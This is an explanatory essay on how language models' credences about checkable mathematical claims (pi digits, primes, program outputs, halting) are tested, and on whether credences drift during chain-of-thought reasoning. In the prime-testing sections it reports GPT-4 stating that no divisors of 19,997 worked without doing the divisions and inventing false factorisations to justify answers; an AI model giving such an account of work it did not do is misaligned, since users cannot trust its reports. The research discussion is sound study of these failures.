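Hu and colleagues (2023) trained language models to match a whole distribution in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. Given a question X and an answer Y, they wanted to sample a connecting chain of thought Z with probability

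p(Z | X, Y) = p(X Z Y) / (sum of p(X Z′ Y) over all chains Z′),

where p is the original model's probability for the whole text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 chains of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum. Hu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model with objectives from generative flow networks, a method that trains a sampler to produce each item in proportion to a score. The fine-tuned model can then generate varied chains directly, where ordinary reward training tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring ones.

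This is amortized inference in the strict sense, and it shows that a language model can learn to approximate a distribution too large to calculate. But the target comes from the original model's probabilities, so if that model gives a high probability to a chain with a false step, even a perfect sampler will produce that chain with the probability the target assigns it.

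## Tests on digits, primes and program outputs

Tests often use digits of pi, primes and program outputs because a computer can check such claims quickly, while a language model answering in one pass often has to guess. Most of the experiments below recorded only whether the guess was right, so a model that gives a true claim a credence of 0.49 would get the same accuracy score as one that gives it 0.01, since both would answer "false".

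### Digits of pi

A reasoner that can neither recall nor compute a digit can sensibly give a credence of 0.1 to each possible value. Roba and Podnieks mention that Plouffe searched the first trillion digits for patterns in 2022 and found none. The early digits, however, appear often in the text that language models learn from. A model should be almost certain of the digits it has memorised and give 0.1 to each value of the rest, so a good test checks whether the model can tell which digits it knows.

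Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, built a small version of this test. They trained a 19-million-parameter transformer from scratch on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each training answer was a randomly chosen true statement about the digit, such as whether it is even or how it is spelled. Early digits came up more often than late ones, so the transformer had more chances to learn them.

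The probability of an answer here mixes uncertainty about the digit with uncertainty about the wording. Suppose that the digit is 7 and that one answer in five simply names the digit. A model that knows the digit gives the sentence "That is the number 7" a probability of 0.2. A model with no idea gives it 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Johnson and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty by training the network on pairs of answers to the same request. They then calculate

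C = P(answer) / P(same answer, after seeing another expert give it).

If the model already knows the digit, seeing the other answer does not help, and C = 0.2/0.2 = 1. If it has no idea, the other answer reveals the digit, and C = 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. If one answer in five says whether the digit is odd or even, C for "That's an odd number" is (0.5 × 0.2)/0.2 = 0.5. In each case C equals the sensible credence in the claim, and we can calculate it without asking the model for a number.

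The researchers sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits and checked them all. For a calibrated model, the share of false statements should be at most 1 − C, and the observed share was generally slightly below that. Filtering statements by C left no more false ones than filtering by the usual measures. C sometimes exceeded 1, so the network was not perfectly calibrated. Values of 10,000 or more tended to occur when the sampled statement was malformed.

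This shows that a network can learn which digits it can get right. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose models, which are normally trained on the digits of pi as one long string instead of a list of numbered facts. Such a model might be able to continue the string for hundreds of digits but not give the digit at position 240, because that also requires counting. A tester can separate the two abilities by giving only the position in some questions and the twenty preceding digits in others.

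Reasoning helps a little, since a model that reasons at length can work out some digits of pi from a series. With code execution, it can easily compute the first few million. Neither helps with the digit at position 10^100, so the credence in each possible digit should stay at 0.1.

### Whether models favour some digits

A model may assign one digit a higher probability than the others even when its guesses are no better than chance. If it gives 0.6 to one digit and divides the remaining 0.4 equally among the other nine, its average Brier score over the ten claims, one for each possible digit, is 0.118, compared with 0.090 if it gives each digit 0.1.

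Lovering and colleagues gave models sentences about drawing a whole number uniformly from a short interval and examined the probabilities of the next token. The correct distributions had an average entropy of 2.27 bits, about the same as an even choice among five numbers. GPT-4-turbo fell 1.54 bits short, leaving roughly the entropy of an even choice among 1.7 numbers. GPT-4o fell 0.92 bits short. In the open models, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant reduced entropy by 1.19 bits on average. Some of the bias toward particular numbers may come from the training text, in which numbers ending in 5 are more common than numbers ending in 7.

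These figures, like the same researchers' results on coloured marbles, are next-token probabilities, not credences in a claim. A tester who wants a chat model's credences in claims about a digit of pi should therefore ask about each claim separately.

Even so, an answer of 10% could be something the model has read about pi. Pseudorandom sequences, which a fixed rule generates but which look random, avoid this problem if the tester chooses the rule well. Take the rule "multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16". Starting from 1, it gives

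1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, …

and goes through all 16 values before repeating. A reasoner who sees no pattern might give each value a credence of 1/16. One who notices that odd and even numbers alternate should give 1/8 to each value of the right kind, and one who works out the rule should be certain of the next number.

Networks can learn to exploit rules of this type. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on many such sequences in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*. The networks could continue sequences with multipliers and increments absent from the training data, for divisors as large as 2^32. A tester who assumed that these numbers were unpredictable would mistake a correct prediction for overconfidence.

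A cryptographic hash function is a safer choice. SHA-256, for example, turns any text into 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), and cryptographers know no quicker way to predict them than to calculate them. A model that has not done the calculation should assign a credence of 1/16 to each possible value of the last digit. A model that can execute code can find the digit with one line of code.

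### Primality questions in 2023

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave 500 primes between 1,000 and 20,000 to ChatGPT and GPT-4 and asked whether each number was prime. The models usually began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. ChatGPT gave the wrong answer for 67.8% of the numbers and GPT-4 for 74.8%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced the error rates to 0.4% and 7.4%.

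The direct answers look less foolish next to the base rate. Only 11% of the whole numbers in this range are prime, so a reasoner with no time to check anything could reasonably have a credence of 0.11, answer "no" every time and get all 500 questions wrong. Ruling out 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors raises the chance only to 48%, so "no" is still the better guess. (A model could reasonably start higher, since people seldom ask whether an even number is prime.)

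GPT-4 justified one wrong answer with the claim that 13 × 745 = 9,677, although the product is 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues asked it in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, it said no. Asked separately like this, GPT-4 rejected 92.5% of its false factorisations and ChatGPT rejected 36.9%. The researchers conclude that a model commits to an answer with its first word and then makes up a justification that it can recognise as wrong when asked separately.

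That is plausible, but the correct answer to all of these follow-up questions was also "no". Only one number in thirteen is divisible by 13, so a model that has checked nothing should also reject 13 as a factor. The 92.5% would be better evidence of recognition if the researchers had included some true factors and GPT-4 had accepted them. They also had no access to the models' output probabilities, so the experiment did not measure the models' credences.

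### How a test made only of primes misled

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test in the paper's first edition used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of them as prime in March and 2.4% in June.

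Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. The apparent collapse in ability was mostly a change in the default guess. They also noticed that the March version listed the divisors it needed to try for 19,997 and then wrote that none of them worked, without doing any of the divisions.

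Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, drawn evenly from all those between 1,000 and 20,000. This made half the numbers prime, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

| Model | Direct answer | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 60.4% | 76.2% |

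The 84.0% is consistent with the finding that the March version called almost everything prime, because the two tests used different kinds of composites. If GPT-4 still recognised 97.6% of the primes, an overall score of 84.0% means that it identified about 70% of the composites. Checking the last digit would identify 67% of them, the share of composites in this range that are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used no such composites. Both results are therefore what one would expect from a model that checks the last digit and otherwise answers "prime". GPT-4 may have done somewhat more than that. Chen and colleagues read eight of its step-by-step answers and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct, though in one case it wrongly said that dividing 4,323 by 3 leaves a remainder.

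The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, and its average response had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. It had stopped reasoning, whatever the prompt asked for. Chen and colleagues describe the tendency to answer "composite" as a strong bias, but the underlying preference could have been mild, because they ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which magnifies small preferences. A model that gave "No" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" 0.4 at a temperature of 1 would write "No" about 98% of the time at 0.1.

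The published accuracy figures do not distinguish a model that gives every number a 0.4 chance of being prime from one that gives every number a 0.01 chance, but the difference matters a lot when judging credences. On a test where half the numbers are prime, the first model has a Brier score of 0.26, almost as good as the 0.25 for always saying 0.5, while the second scores 0.49.

### Later models on primes

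Rahman (2025), in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, asked five chat systems 25 primality questions around the start of 2025, about numbers with between one and 54 digits. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did best, while the smaller o1-mini did about as well as the three systems without special reasoning training. The systems made the most errors on large primes, except for famous primes of the form 2^p − 1, which they identified correctly whatever their size. But they often mislabelled 2^27 − 1 and 2^29 − 1 as prime.

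Calling 2^27 − 1 prime is a worse mistake than calling 2^29 − 1 prime. A number of the form 2^p − 1 can be prime only if p is prime, and 27 is not, so a sensible credence that 2^27 − 1 is prime is 0. The exponent 29 is prime, and eight of the eleven prime exponents up to 31 give a prime. A model that knew only this could reasonably have a credence of 0.73 in the false claim that 2^29 − 1 is prime. Rahman scored only whether answers were right or wrong, so the results don't show whether the systems were more confident in their mistakes than these credences would justify.

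Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, came closer to measuring confidence. Six models answered 100 mathematics questions, some of them about primes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R2 and DeepSeek R1 got 95% to 97% right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90%, and the older Claude 3 Haiku and the small Gemma 2 2B got 38% and 22%. Three other models then bet invented coins, at even odds, on whether each answer was correct. The betting models were given a short description of each answering model, but not its name, and received the results after every 25 questions.

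| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The stakes clearly carried information, but much of it may have been about the models rather than the questions. Always betting that the four strong models were right and the two weak ones wrong would have won 86.2% of the bets, more than the 81.5% that the betting models won overall. The stakes also can't be read as credences, because at even odds a bettor who cares only about the expected number of coins should stake the maximum on anything above 50%, subject to the budget. Having the models bet on the claims themselves would have been a better test of logical uncertainty.

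The questions in all these studies are trivial for a model that can run code. A standard primality test takes far less than a second on a 54-digit number, and the only remaining doubt is whether the program is correct.

### What small networks learn about factors

Researchers can look more closely at small networks trained for a single task. In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to classify numbers up to 10^13 as squarefree or not. A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1, such as 4, 9 or 25, divides it. To make squares hard to spot, Lowry-Duda gave the networks only each number's remainders when divided by each of the first 100 primes.

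About 60.8% of whole numbers are squarefree, so always answering "yes" is right that often. The best network reached 70.64% accuracy. A network that saw only the remainders after division by 2 and 3 reached 70.1%, which suggests that the best network relied mostly on divisibility by these two primes. Half of all even numbers are divisible by 4, so even numbers are squarefree less often than odd ones. Similarly, a third of the multiples of 3 are divisible by 9, so multiples of 3 are squarefree less often than other numbers.

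| Divisible by | Share of all numbers | Chance of being squarefree |
|---|---|---|
| Neither 2 nor 3 | 1/3 | 91% |
| 3 but not 2 | 1/6 | 61% |
| 2 but not 3 | 1/3 | 46% |
| 2 and 3 | 1/6 | 30% |

The percentages in the last column are the sensible credences for a reasoner who knows only whether the number is divisible by 2 and by 3. The best guess is "yes" in the first two rows and "no" in the others, the same as if the reasoner knew only whether the number was even. Also knowing whether it is divisible by 3 therefore leaves accuracy at 70.3%, but it improves the Brier score from 0.197 to 0.184. The networks' training objective rewards credences like those in the table, though Lowry-Duda reports only how many answers were right.

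Lowry-Duda also trained networks on the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers that are not squarefree, 1 for squarefree numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for those with an odd number. For example, it is 1 for 35 = 5 × 7 and −1 for 30 = 2 × 3 × 5. The networks got 50.98% right, compared with 39.2% for always answering 0. All of this gain came from recognising numbers that are not squarefree, and the networks did no better than chance at telling 1 from −1. Lowry-Duda ends with a challenge to distinguish 1 from −1 more than 51% of the time, using only information that is quick to compute.

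The challenge is likely to be hard because mathematicians expect the signs to behave like coin tosses, as Pozdnyakov (2026) explains in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*. For example, the sum of the first N values should be little more than √N in size. Stated precisely, this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed.

Pozdnyakov proves that several standard ways of training a network fail on this function. One theorem covers a network that is given either a number's remainders or its digits in a prime base, and is trained by gradient descent with some noise. If the number of training steps and the precision grow at most polynomially with input length, the probability that the trained network does noticeably better than always answering 0 shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. The proof requires a particular encoding of the numbers,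 so it does not cover an ordinary transformer that learns its own encoding, but Pozdnyakov expects that such a model would fail too.

A credence of 0.5 in each sign is therefore sensible for a large squarefree number that nobody has factored, but not for 35, which is easy to factor. The theorems concern what a network can learn from examples, so they do not limit a reasoning model that factors the number.

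François Charton and Ashvni Narayanan found a sharper division between success and failure in *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025). They had networks compute many steps at once of the Collatz rule, which halves an even number n and replaces an odd one with (3n + 1)/2. Accuracy was 99.7% with numbers written in base 24 or 32, but only 25% in base 3. In every base, the networks were nearly perfect on numbers with certain remainders after division by a power of two, and right less than 1% of the time on all others. In over 90% of the failures, the network did the right arithmetic but repeated a step the wrong number of times.

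A well-calibrated network of this kind would be almost certain of its answers on the classes it had learned and very unsure elsewhere. Because the classes are so distinct, they would allow an unusually clear comparison of credence with accuracy.

### Program outputs

Predicting a program's output takes the same kind of work as a Collatz jump, but with a new rule each time. Chen and colleagues included one such task, in which they asked models how many happy numbers there were in intervals of six to ten numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

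In March 2023, GPT-4 answered 83.6% of the questions correctly when asked to reason step by step, and 27.0% when asked for only the answer. In June it did not reason step by step when asked to, and got 35.2% right. About one number in seven is happy. If happy numbers were scattered independently, always answering "one" would be right about 38% of the time. GPT-4's answers without reasoning were therefore no better than a constant guess.

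Chen and colleagues write that the June version strongly believed that every interval contained 0 or 1 happy numbers. But these are the two most probable counts and together cover about two thirds of the cases. A model with sensible credences would also answer 0 or 1 if it had to give a single number without calculating.

The best-known benchmark for program outputs is *CRUXEval*, by Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024). It consists of 800 short Python functions, each with an input, and a model has to state exactly what the function returns. GPT-4 got 81% right with step-by-step reasoning. Developers have since trained models on records of running programs. The records used to train Meta's Code World Model (2025) list the value of each variable after each line of code. This training should make a model better at tracing a program step by step in writing.

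An exact-match score does not measure credence, and for many programs it is hard to say what a sensible credence would be. Before any calculation, 0.5 might be reasonable for a function that returns true or false, but a function that returns a sentence has countless possible outputs. Two practical solutions are to turn each question into a claim with a known base rate, such as "the result is an even number", or to sample the model's answer repeatedly. A model with a code tool can run the program and get the answer at once, so it should rarely report a credence as uncertain as 0.8.

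### Whether a program halts

If a program is known to stop, running it long enough will show whether any claim about its output is true or false. Running a program can't always settle a halting question, which asks whether the program ever stops. The run can show that it does, but a program that is still running after a million steps might stop at the next one.

The happy-number rule makes a simple example. A program that applies the rule until it reaches 1 stops quickly if it starts from 13. If it starts from 4, it produces

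4, 16, 37, 58, 89, 145, 42, 20, 4, …

and the second 4 proves that it will go round forever. This argument settles every starting number, because the sums of squares soon become small and some value has to come up again. Other programs never repeat a state, and one then needs a different proof for each of them. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single program can give the right verdict for all programs, and this applies to language models as well.

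Waiting still provides evidence. Suppose that half the programs in some collection stop, and that 80% of those do so within 1,000 steps. For a program that is still running after 1,000 steps, the credence that it will stop should fall from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

As the program keeps running, the reasoner's credence that it will stop falls further, but only a proof can bring that credence to 0. If the program runs forever and the reasoner cannot prove this from its axioms, even a logical inductor keeps its credence above 0.

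Testers who run programs with a time limit to label whether they halt will sometimes be wrong. One Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) with five internal states and two symbols runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. A tester who gave up after ten million steps would have wrongly labelled it as never halting. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no machine of this size that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops runs for longer. A computer can now determine whether any of these machines halts by running it for that many steps.

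Recent models do well at judging whether ordinary programs halt. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested models on C programs from SV-COMP 2025, a competition for tools that check software. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extra computation for each program, would have ranked just behind the best specialised tool. The models often failed to supply a valid proof of their verdict, and they did worse on longer programs.

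The scoring in SV-COMP says something about credence, though only roughly. A tool gains 2 points for correctly answering that a program stops and loses 32 if that answer is wrong. For the opposite answer it gains 1 point or loses 16, and it scores 0 if it does not answer. With a credence p that the program stops, the expected score for saying so is

2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32,

which is positive only if p is above 0.94. The threshold for the other answer is the same. A model that aimed for the highest score would answer only if its credence was above 0.94 or below 0.06. Its verdicts would reveal this much and nothing about how it divides the range in between.

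### A test that would measure credences

A decisive test needs claims for which the tester knows both whether they are true and what probability a reasoner without time to calculate should assign them. Claims about digits, primes and program outputs meet this condition.

- For hash digits, the claim is that the last hexadecimal digit of the SHA-256 hash of a given text is less than k, where k varies from 1 to 15. The right credence is k/16.
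- For primes, the tester draws 12-digit numbers at random from those that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide. About 14% of these are prime.
- For halting, the tester picks five-state Turing machines that are still running after 100 steps, half of which eventually stop, and tells the model about the even split. The starting credence should be 0.5.

About 1,300 claims in each family would be enough. If a model gives 0.5 to every halting claim but 55% of the machines stop, a sample of this size would reveal the error about 95% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. For primes, it would reveal a gap of about 3.5 percentage points. Each claim should use a different text, number or machine.

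The tester should put every claim to the model under three conditions: an immediate answer, an answer after reasoning without tools, and an answer with code execution. That makes 11,700 questions. In half of them, the model should give its credence that the claim is false, to offset any tendency to give high numbers. The tester must explain in the prompt how the claims were chosen, because it is unfair to penalize a model for using the wrong base rate if nobody has told it the right one.

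For immediate answers, these are the Brier scores to compare with:

| Family | Sensible credence without calculation | Its expected Brier score | Score for always saying 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash digits | k/16 | 0.177 | 0.25 |
| Primes | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Halting | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The tester can also score the hash claims more precisely, because the right credence is known to be k/16. Averaging the squared difference between the model's credence and k/16 gives a score that doesn't depend on how the hashes turn out. An average of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. A model that does well on remote digits of pi but badly on the hash claims has probably memorised 10% as the answer for digits of pi.

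A score well below the table's would mean that the model had used information about the individual claims. This is quite possible for primes, since a single forward pass may be enough to test divisibility by 7 or 11. It would be very surprising for hash digits, and the tester should first check that the model could not run code. With code execution, scores in all three families should be close to 0. A model that can run the program but still assigns a probability of 0.5 has failed to use its tools. Assigning 0.99 without running anything is overconfident, even if the claim is true.

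## How credences move during chain-of-thought reasoning

A model's credence in a claim can change at every point in a long chain of thought. A large change can be reasonable, since checking a multiplication once more can move a credence from 0.14 to 1. The martingale property requires the expected future credence to equal the present one, so it rules out only changes that the reasoner could have expected on average.

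### Why a Bayesian expects no change on average

Suppose a reasoner gives a claim A a credence of 0.6 and is about to learn the result of a test that it thinks has an even chance of passing. If a pass would raise the credence to 0.9, a fail must lower it to 0.3, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. In general, adding up over the possible results e,

Σ P(e) × P(A | e) = Σ P(A and e) = P(A).

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because exactly one of the results will occur. The left side is the expected credence after a Bayesian update. A reasoner whose credence in a claim is 0.6 today, but who expects it to be 0.7 tomorrow, would sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 60 cents while expecting to buy it back for 70 cents.

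The property concerns the average change, so the direction of a change can still be predictable. If a calculation will settle a claim that now has a credence of 0.9, the credence will rise by 0.1 nine times out of ten and fall by 0.9 the other time, for an average change of zero.

A chain of thought without tools adds no new evidence about the world. A logically omniscient Bayesian would therefore not change its credence, and would trivially satisfy the property that the expected later credence equals the current one. For a limited reasoner, the result of a calculation can serve as the evidence e. In Corfield's example of the cone formula, someone with a credence of 0.5 in the formula expects it to pass a check with probability 0.6. A pass raises the credence to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and a fail lowers it to 0, so the expected credence after the check is still 0.5.

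This derivation assumes that the reasoner has coherent credences about the results of its own calculations, which a limited reasoner need not have. There is still a practical reason to want the property. If a model's final credences are well calibrated on the claims to which it first gave 0.6, their average matches the share of those claims that are true. If that average is 0.75, the starting credence was too low.

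The Bayesian argument is about the reasoner's own expectation, but a tester averages over a particular set of questions, and the two can differ if the questions are unusual. For example, if a model sensibly gives large numbers a 14% chance of being prime, its credences will drift upward on a test made up only of primes, however well it reasons.

### The version for logical inductors

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for logical inductors:

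Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)].

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, f(n) is a later day, and the difference between the two sides goes to 0 as n grows. The theorem requires that a fast program can write down the sentences φₙ and that f(n) can be computed in time polynomial in f(n), so the later day can be 2n or 2^n. The axioms must also be strong enough to describe computations, including the inductor's own. Because the result holds only in the limit, a logical inductor can expect its credences to drift on any finite number of days.

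A reasoner can satisfy this condition and still distrust its later credences. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in φ. It is sure that it will work out whether φ is true and then give φ a credence of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected future credence is 0.5, the same as its current one. Logical inductors avoid this because they also satisfy a self-trust theorem. Roughly, if an inductor learned that its later credence in φ would be above p, it would now give φ a credence of at least about p.

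The theorem needs a blurred cut-off at p because of self-referential sentences such as "my later credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". A reasoner who learned for certain that the later credence would be above 0.5 should conclude that the sentence is false and give it a credence of 0.

Another theorem concerns the actual later credences, so it is the closest match to an experiment. If the credence in every φₙ reaches at least 0.7 on day n or later, then any shortfall below 0.7 in the credence on day n itself must shrink to 0 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep buying on day n and selling later at a higher price.

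### Drift in repeated answers

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran the first well-known martingale tests on language models. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and has a model invent the other 50. The invented results add no information about the drug, so on average they should not change the model's prediction for the next real patient.

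Most of the experiments were simpler. The researchers showed models such as Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of 50 coin tosses and had them continue it. Over the next 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, violations were more frequent. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, as did both models tested on short patient records.

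Failures on long sequences are hard to avoid because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small chances of going wrong accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each toss has a 22% chance of going astray within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. The models they tested are also old, and inventing tosses differs from reasoning in an important way, since it reveals nothing new, while a calculation can reveal a logical fact.

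Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to write a long list of answers to the same question, each one a fresh draw from its own credences, and read off the probability of every option before each answer. On a set of common-sense questions, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. If the researchers put five separately sampled answers into the prompt first, most of the drift disappeared. (Fine-tuning also reduced it.)

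Without those extra answers in the prompt, the settled probabilities favoured the right option on only 50% of the questions, compared with 78% when the model answered once in the usual way. The long and unusual prompt may have caused some of that drop. Kim and colleagues conclude that less drift does not guarantee better calibration.

### The Martingale Score

For ordinary chains of thought, the largest study is by He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*. They compared the credence before a stretch of reasoning, b, with the change that followed, Δb, and fitted the line

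Δb = β₀ + β₁ b + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If the martingale property holds, the true slope is zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. They also tried predicting only whether a credence went up or down, but the results looked random. That version would have been harder to interpret anyway, because even an ideal reasoner's direction of change is partly predictable.

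The six models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. They were tested in three domains outside mathematics: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicting from abstracts and reviews whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In each domain, each model worked with no special prompt, a prompt to consider that it might be wrong, and a prompt to argue only for what it already believed, which makes 54 setups with chain-of-thought reasoning.

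The score was positive in 51 of the 54, and significantly so in 48. He and colleagues report means of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. The last figure ignores the signs of the scores. With the signs included, the mean for paper review is 0.057, because all three negative scores occurred there. Averaging the published scores over the six models gives:

| Prompt | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
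|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Consider that you may be wrong | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Argue only for your existing belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

If the score measures entrenchment, the last row should have the highest values. It does for forecasting and, by a small margin, for ChangeMyView, but not for paper review. Perhaps one-sided arguments pushed the credences for most papers towards the same verdict, in which case the credences that started furthest from it would have moved the most. Whatever the reason, the paper review result weakens the case that the score measures the same thing in all three domains.

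DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the six, showed the least entrenchment. Having copies of a model debate each other reduced entrenchment overall. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. For paper review, however, debate scores averaged 0.143, higher than those for a single chain of thought.

These slopes sound small, but they are per reasoning step. Suppose the slope is a constant 0.05 and a credence of 0.5 stays where it is. Each step then multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1.05, so after ten steps a credence of 0.8 becomes

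0.5 + 0.3 × 1.05^10 ≈ 0.99.

If 80% of such claims are true, the Brier score on them worsens from 0.16 to about 0.20. At the ChangeMyView mean of 0.103, the credence would reach 0.99 within five steps. Real slopes may well shrink as credences approach 1, so these figures only illustrate scale.

In forecasting, where He and colleagues could check predictions against the truth, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. According to the fitted line, a setup with a Martingale Score of 0 would do slightly better than always saying 50%, and one with a score of 0.04 would do slightly worse. They found no convincing link for paper review, which they attribute to noisy acceptance decisions. The forecasting result is the best evidence that the score reflects bad reasoning, though the models were close to guessing whatever their score.

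### What else could make the score positive

Random error in the starting credence cannot explain the positive scores, because it biases the slope downward. A credence that is too high by chance will tend to fall at the next measurement, and one that is too low will tend to rise. Let s be the standard deviation of the true starting credences and σ that of independent measurement errors. For a reasoner with a true slope of zero, the measured slope is then

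−σ² / (s² + σ²).

With s = 0.25 and σ = 0.05, the bias is about −0.04, so a true slope of 0.05 would appear as 0.01. If the errors in this study were independent from step to step, entrenchment was stronger than the scores indicate. A tester can remove most of the bias by measuring the starting credence twice, in separate conversations, and using one measurement as the predictor and the other to calculate the change.

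However, the errors may not have been independent, because the credences came from GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rather than from the models themselves. GPT-4o received the whole list of reasoning steps at once and gave its own probability for each step as an outside observer. Its instructions were to use only the current and earlier steps, but it could also see the later ones.

Hindsight of this kind pushes the slope up. Suppose the true credences obey the martingale property, but the judge moves each one a fraction λ of the way towards the next. A credence that is about to rise then already looks higher, and the measured slope becomes

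λ(1 − λ)v / (1 + λ²v),

where v is the variance of the step-by-step changes divided by the variance of the credences. With λ = 0.2 and v = 0.25, the slope is 0.04, slightly more than the mean for forecasting. Nobody has measured how much hindsight GPT-4o actually used. Other judges, including two people who rated about 20 problems each, gave ratings that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but the people had the same instructions, so their ratings could contain the same hindsight. Showing the judge one step at a time would settle the matter.

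A positive slope can also come from good reasoning after an underconfident start. For example, a model might give 0.6 to claims of which 80% are true and 0.4 to claims of which 20% are true, and then work out every one correctly. Its credences would rise by 0.2 on average in the first group and fall by 0.2 in the second, giving a slope of 2. In forecasting, positive slopes are linked with worse Brier scores, which counts against this explanation. In mathematics it would be a serious possibility, since a reasoning model can often settle the claim.

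The score can also miss drift. If every credence rises by 0.1 whatever its starting value, β₀ is 0.1 and the slope is zero, even though the martingale property fails badly. The tests by Falck and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues would detect this drift because they compare average probabilities directly.

### Confidence in the answer a model ends up giving

Many studies track the probability of whichever answer the model finally gives. That probability rises even for an ideal reasoner. Suppose a question has four options that each start at 0.25, and reasoning always leaves one option at 0.7 and the others at 0.1. The credence in the answer the reasoner chooses rises from 0.25 to 0.7 every time, including the 30% of cases where that answer is wrong. The credence in a fixed option, such as B, has an expected final value of 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25, the same as its starting value.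 A test of the martingale property must therefore track a claim chosen before the reasoning starts.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) measures the probability of the final answer after every step to find out whether the chain of thought influences the answer. The measure suits that purpose, but a rise in this probability is not evidence of entrenchment.

The same caution applies to *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), which studies models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model's confidence in a wrong length of 3 inches climbs steeply as the reasoning converges on it. On a set of visual mathematics problems, confidence in the eventual answer rose in much the same way whether the answer was right or wrong. The ideal reasoner above would also show a similar rise for right and wrong answers. The paper's stronger evidence is that, with reasoning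 switched on, the token probabilities of answers became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even where accuracy improved. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a good guide to correctness and often became a better one.

Welch and colleagues explain that once the reasoning has stated a conclusion, the final answer largely repeats it, so the answer's token probability measures consistency with the preceding text. Sampling whole new chains avoids this because each chain can reach a different conclusion. Testers who want a credence after reasoning therefore have good reason to prefer repeated sampling to the probability of the last few tokens.

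### Confidence during mathematical solutions

Several studies have tracked confidence through solutions to mathematics problems, though none tests the martingale property. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) covers 3,119 solutions to competition problems by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Confidence in the answer mostly stayed near its starting level and then jumped close to its final level in a single step. The largest rise in a solution was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

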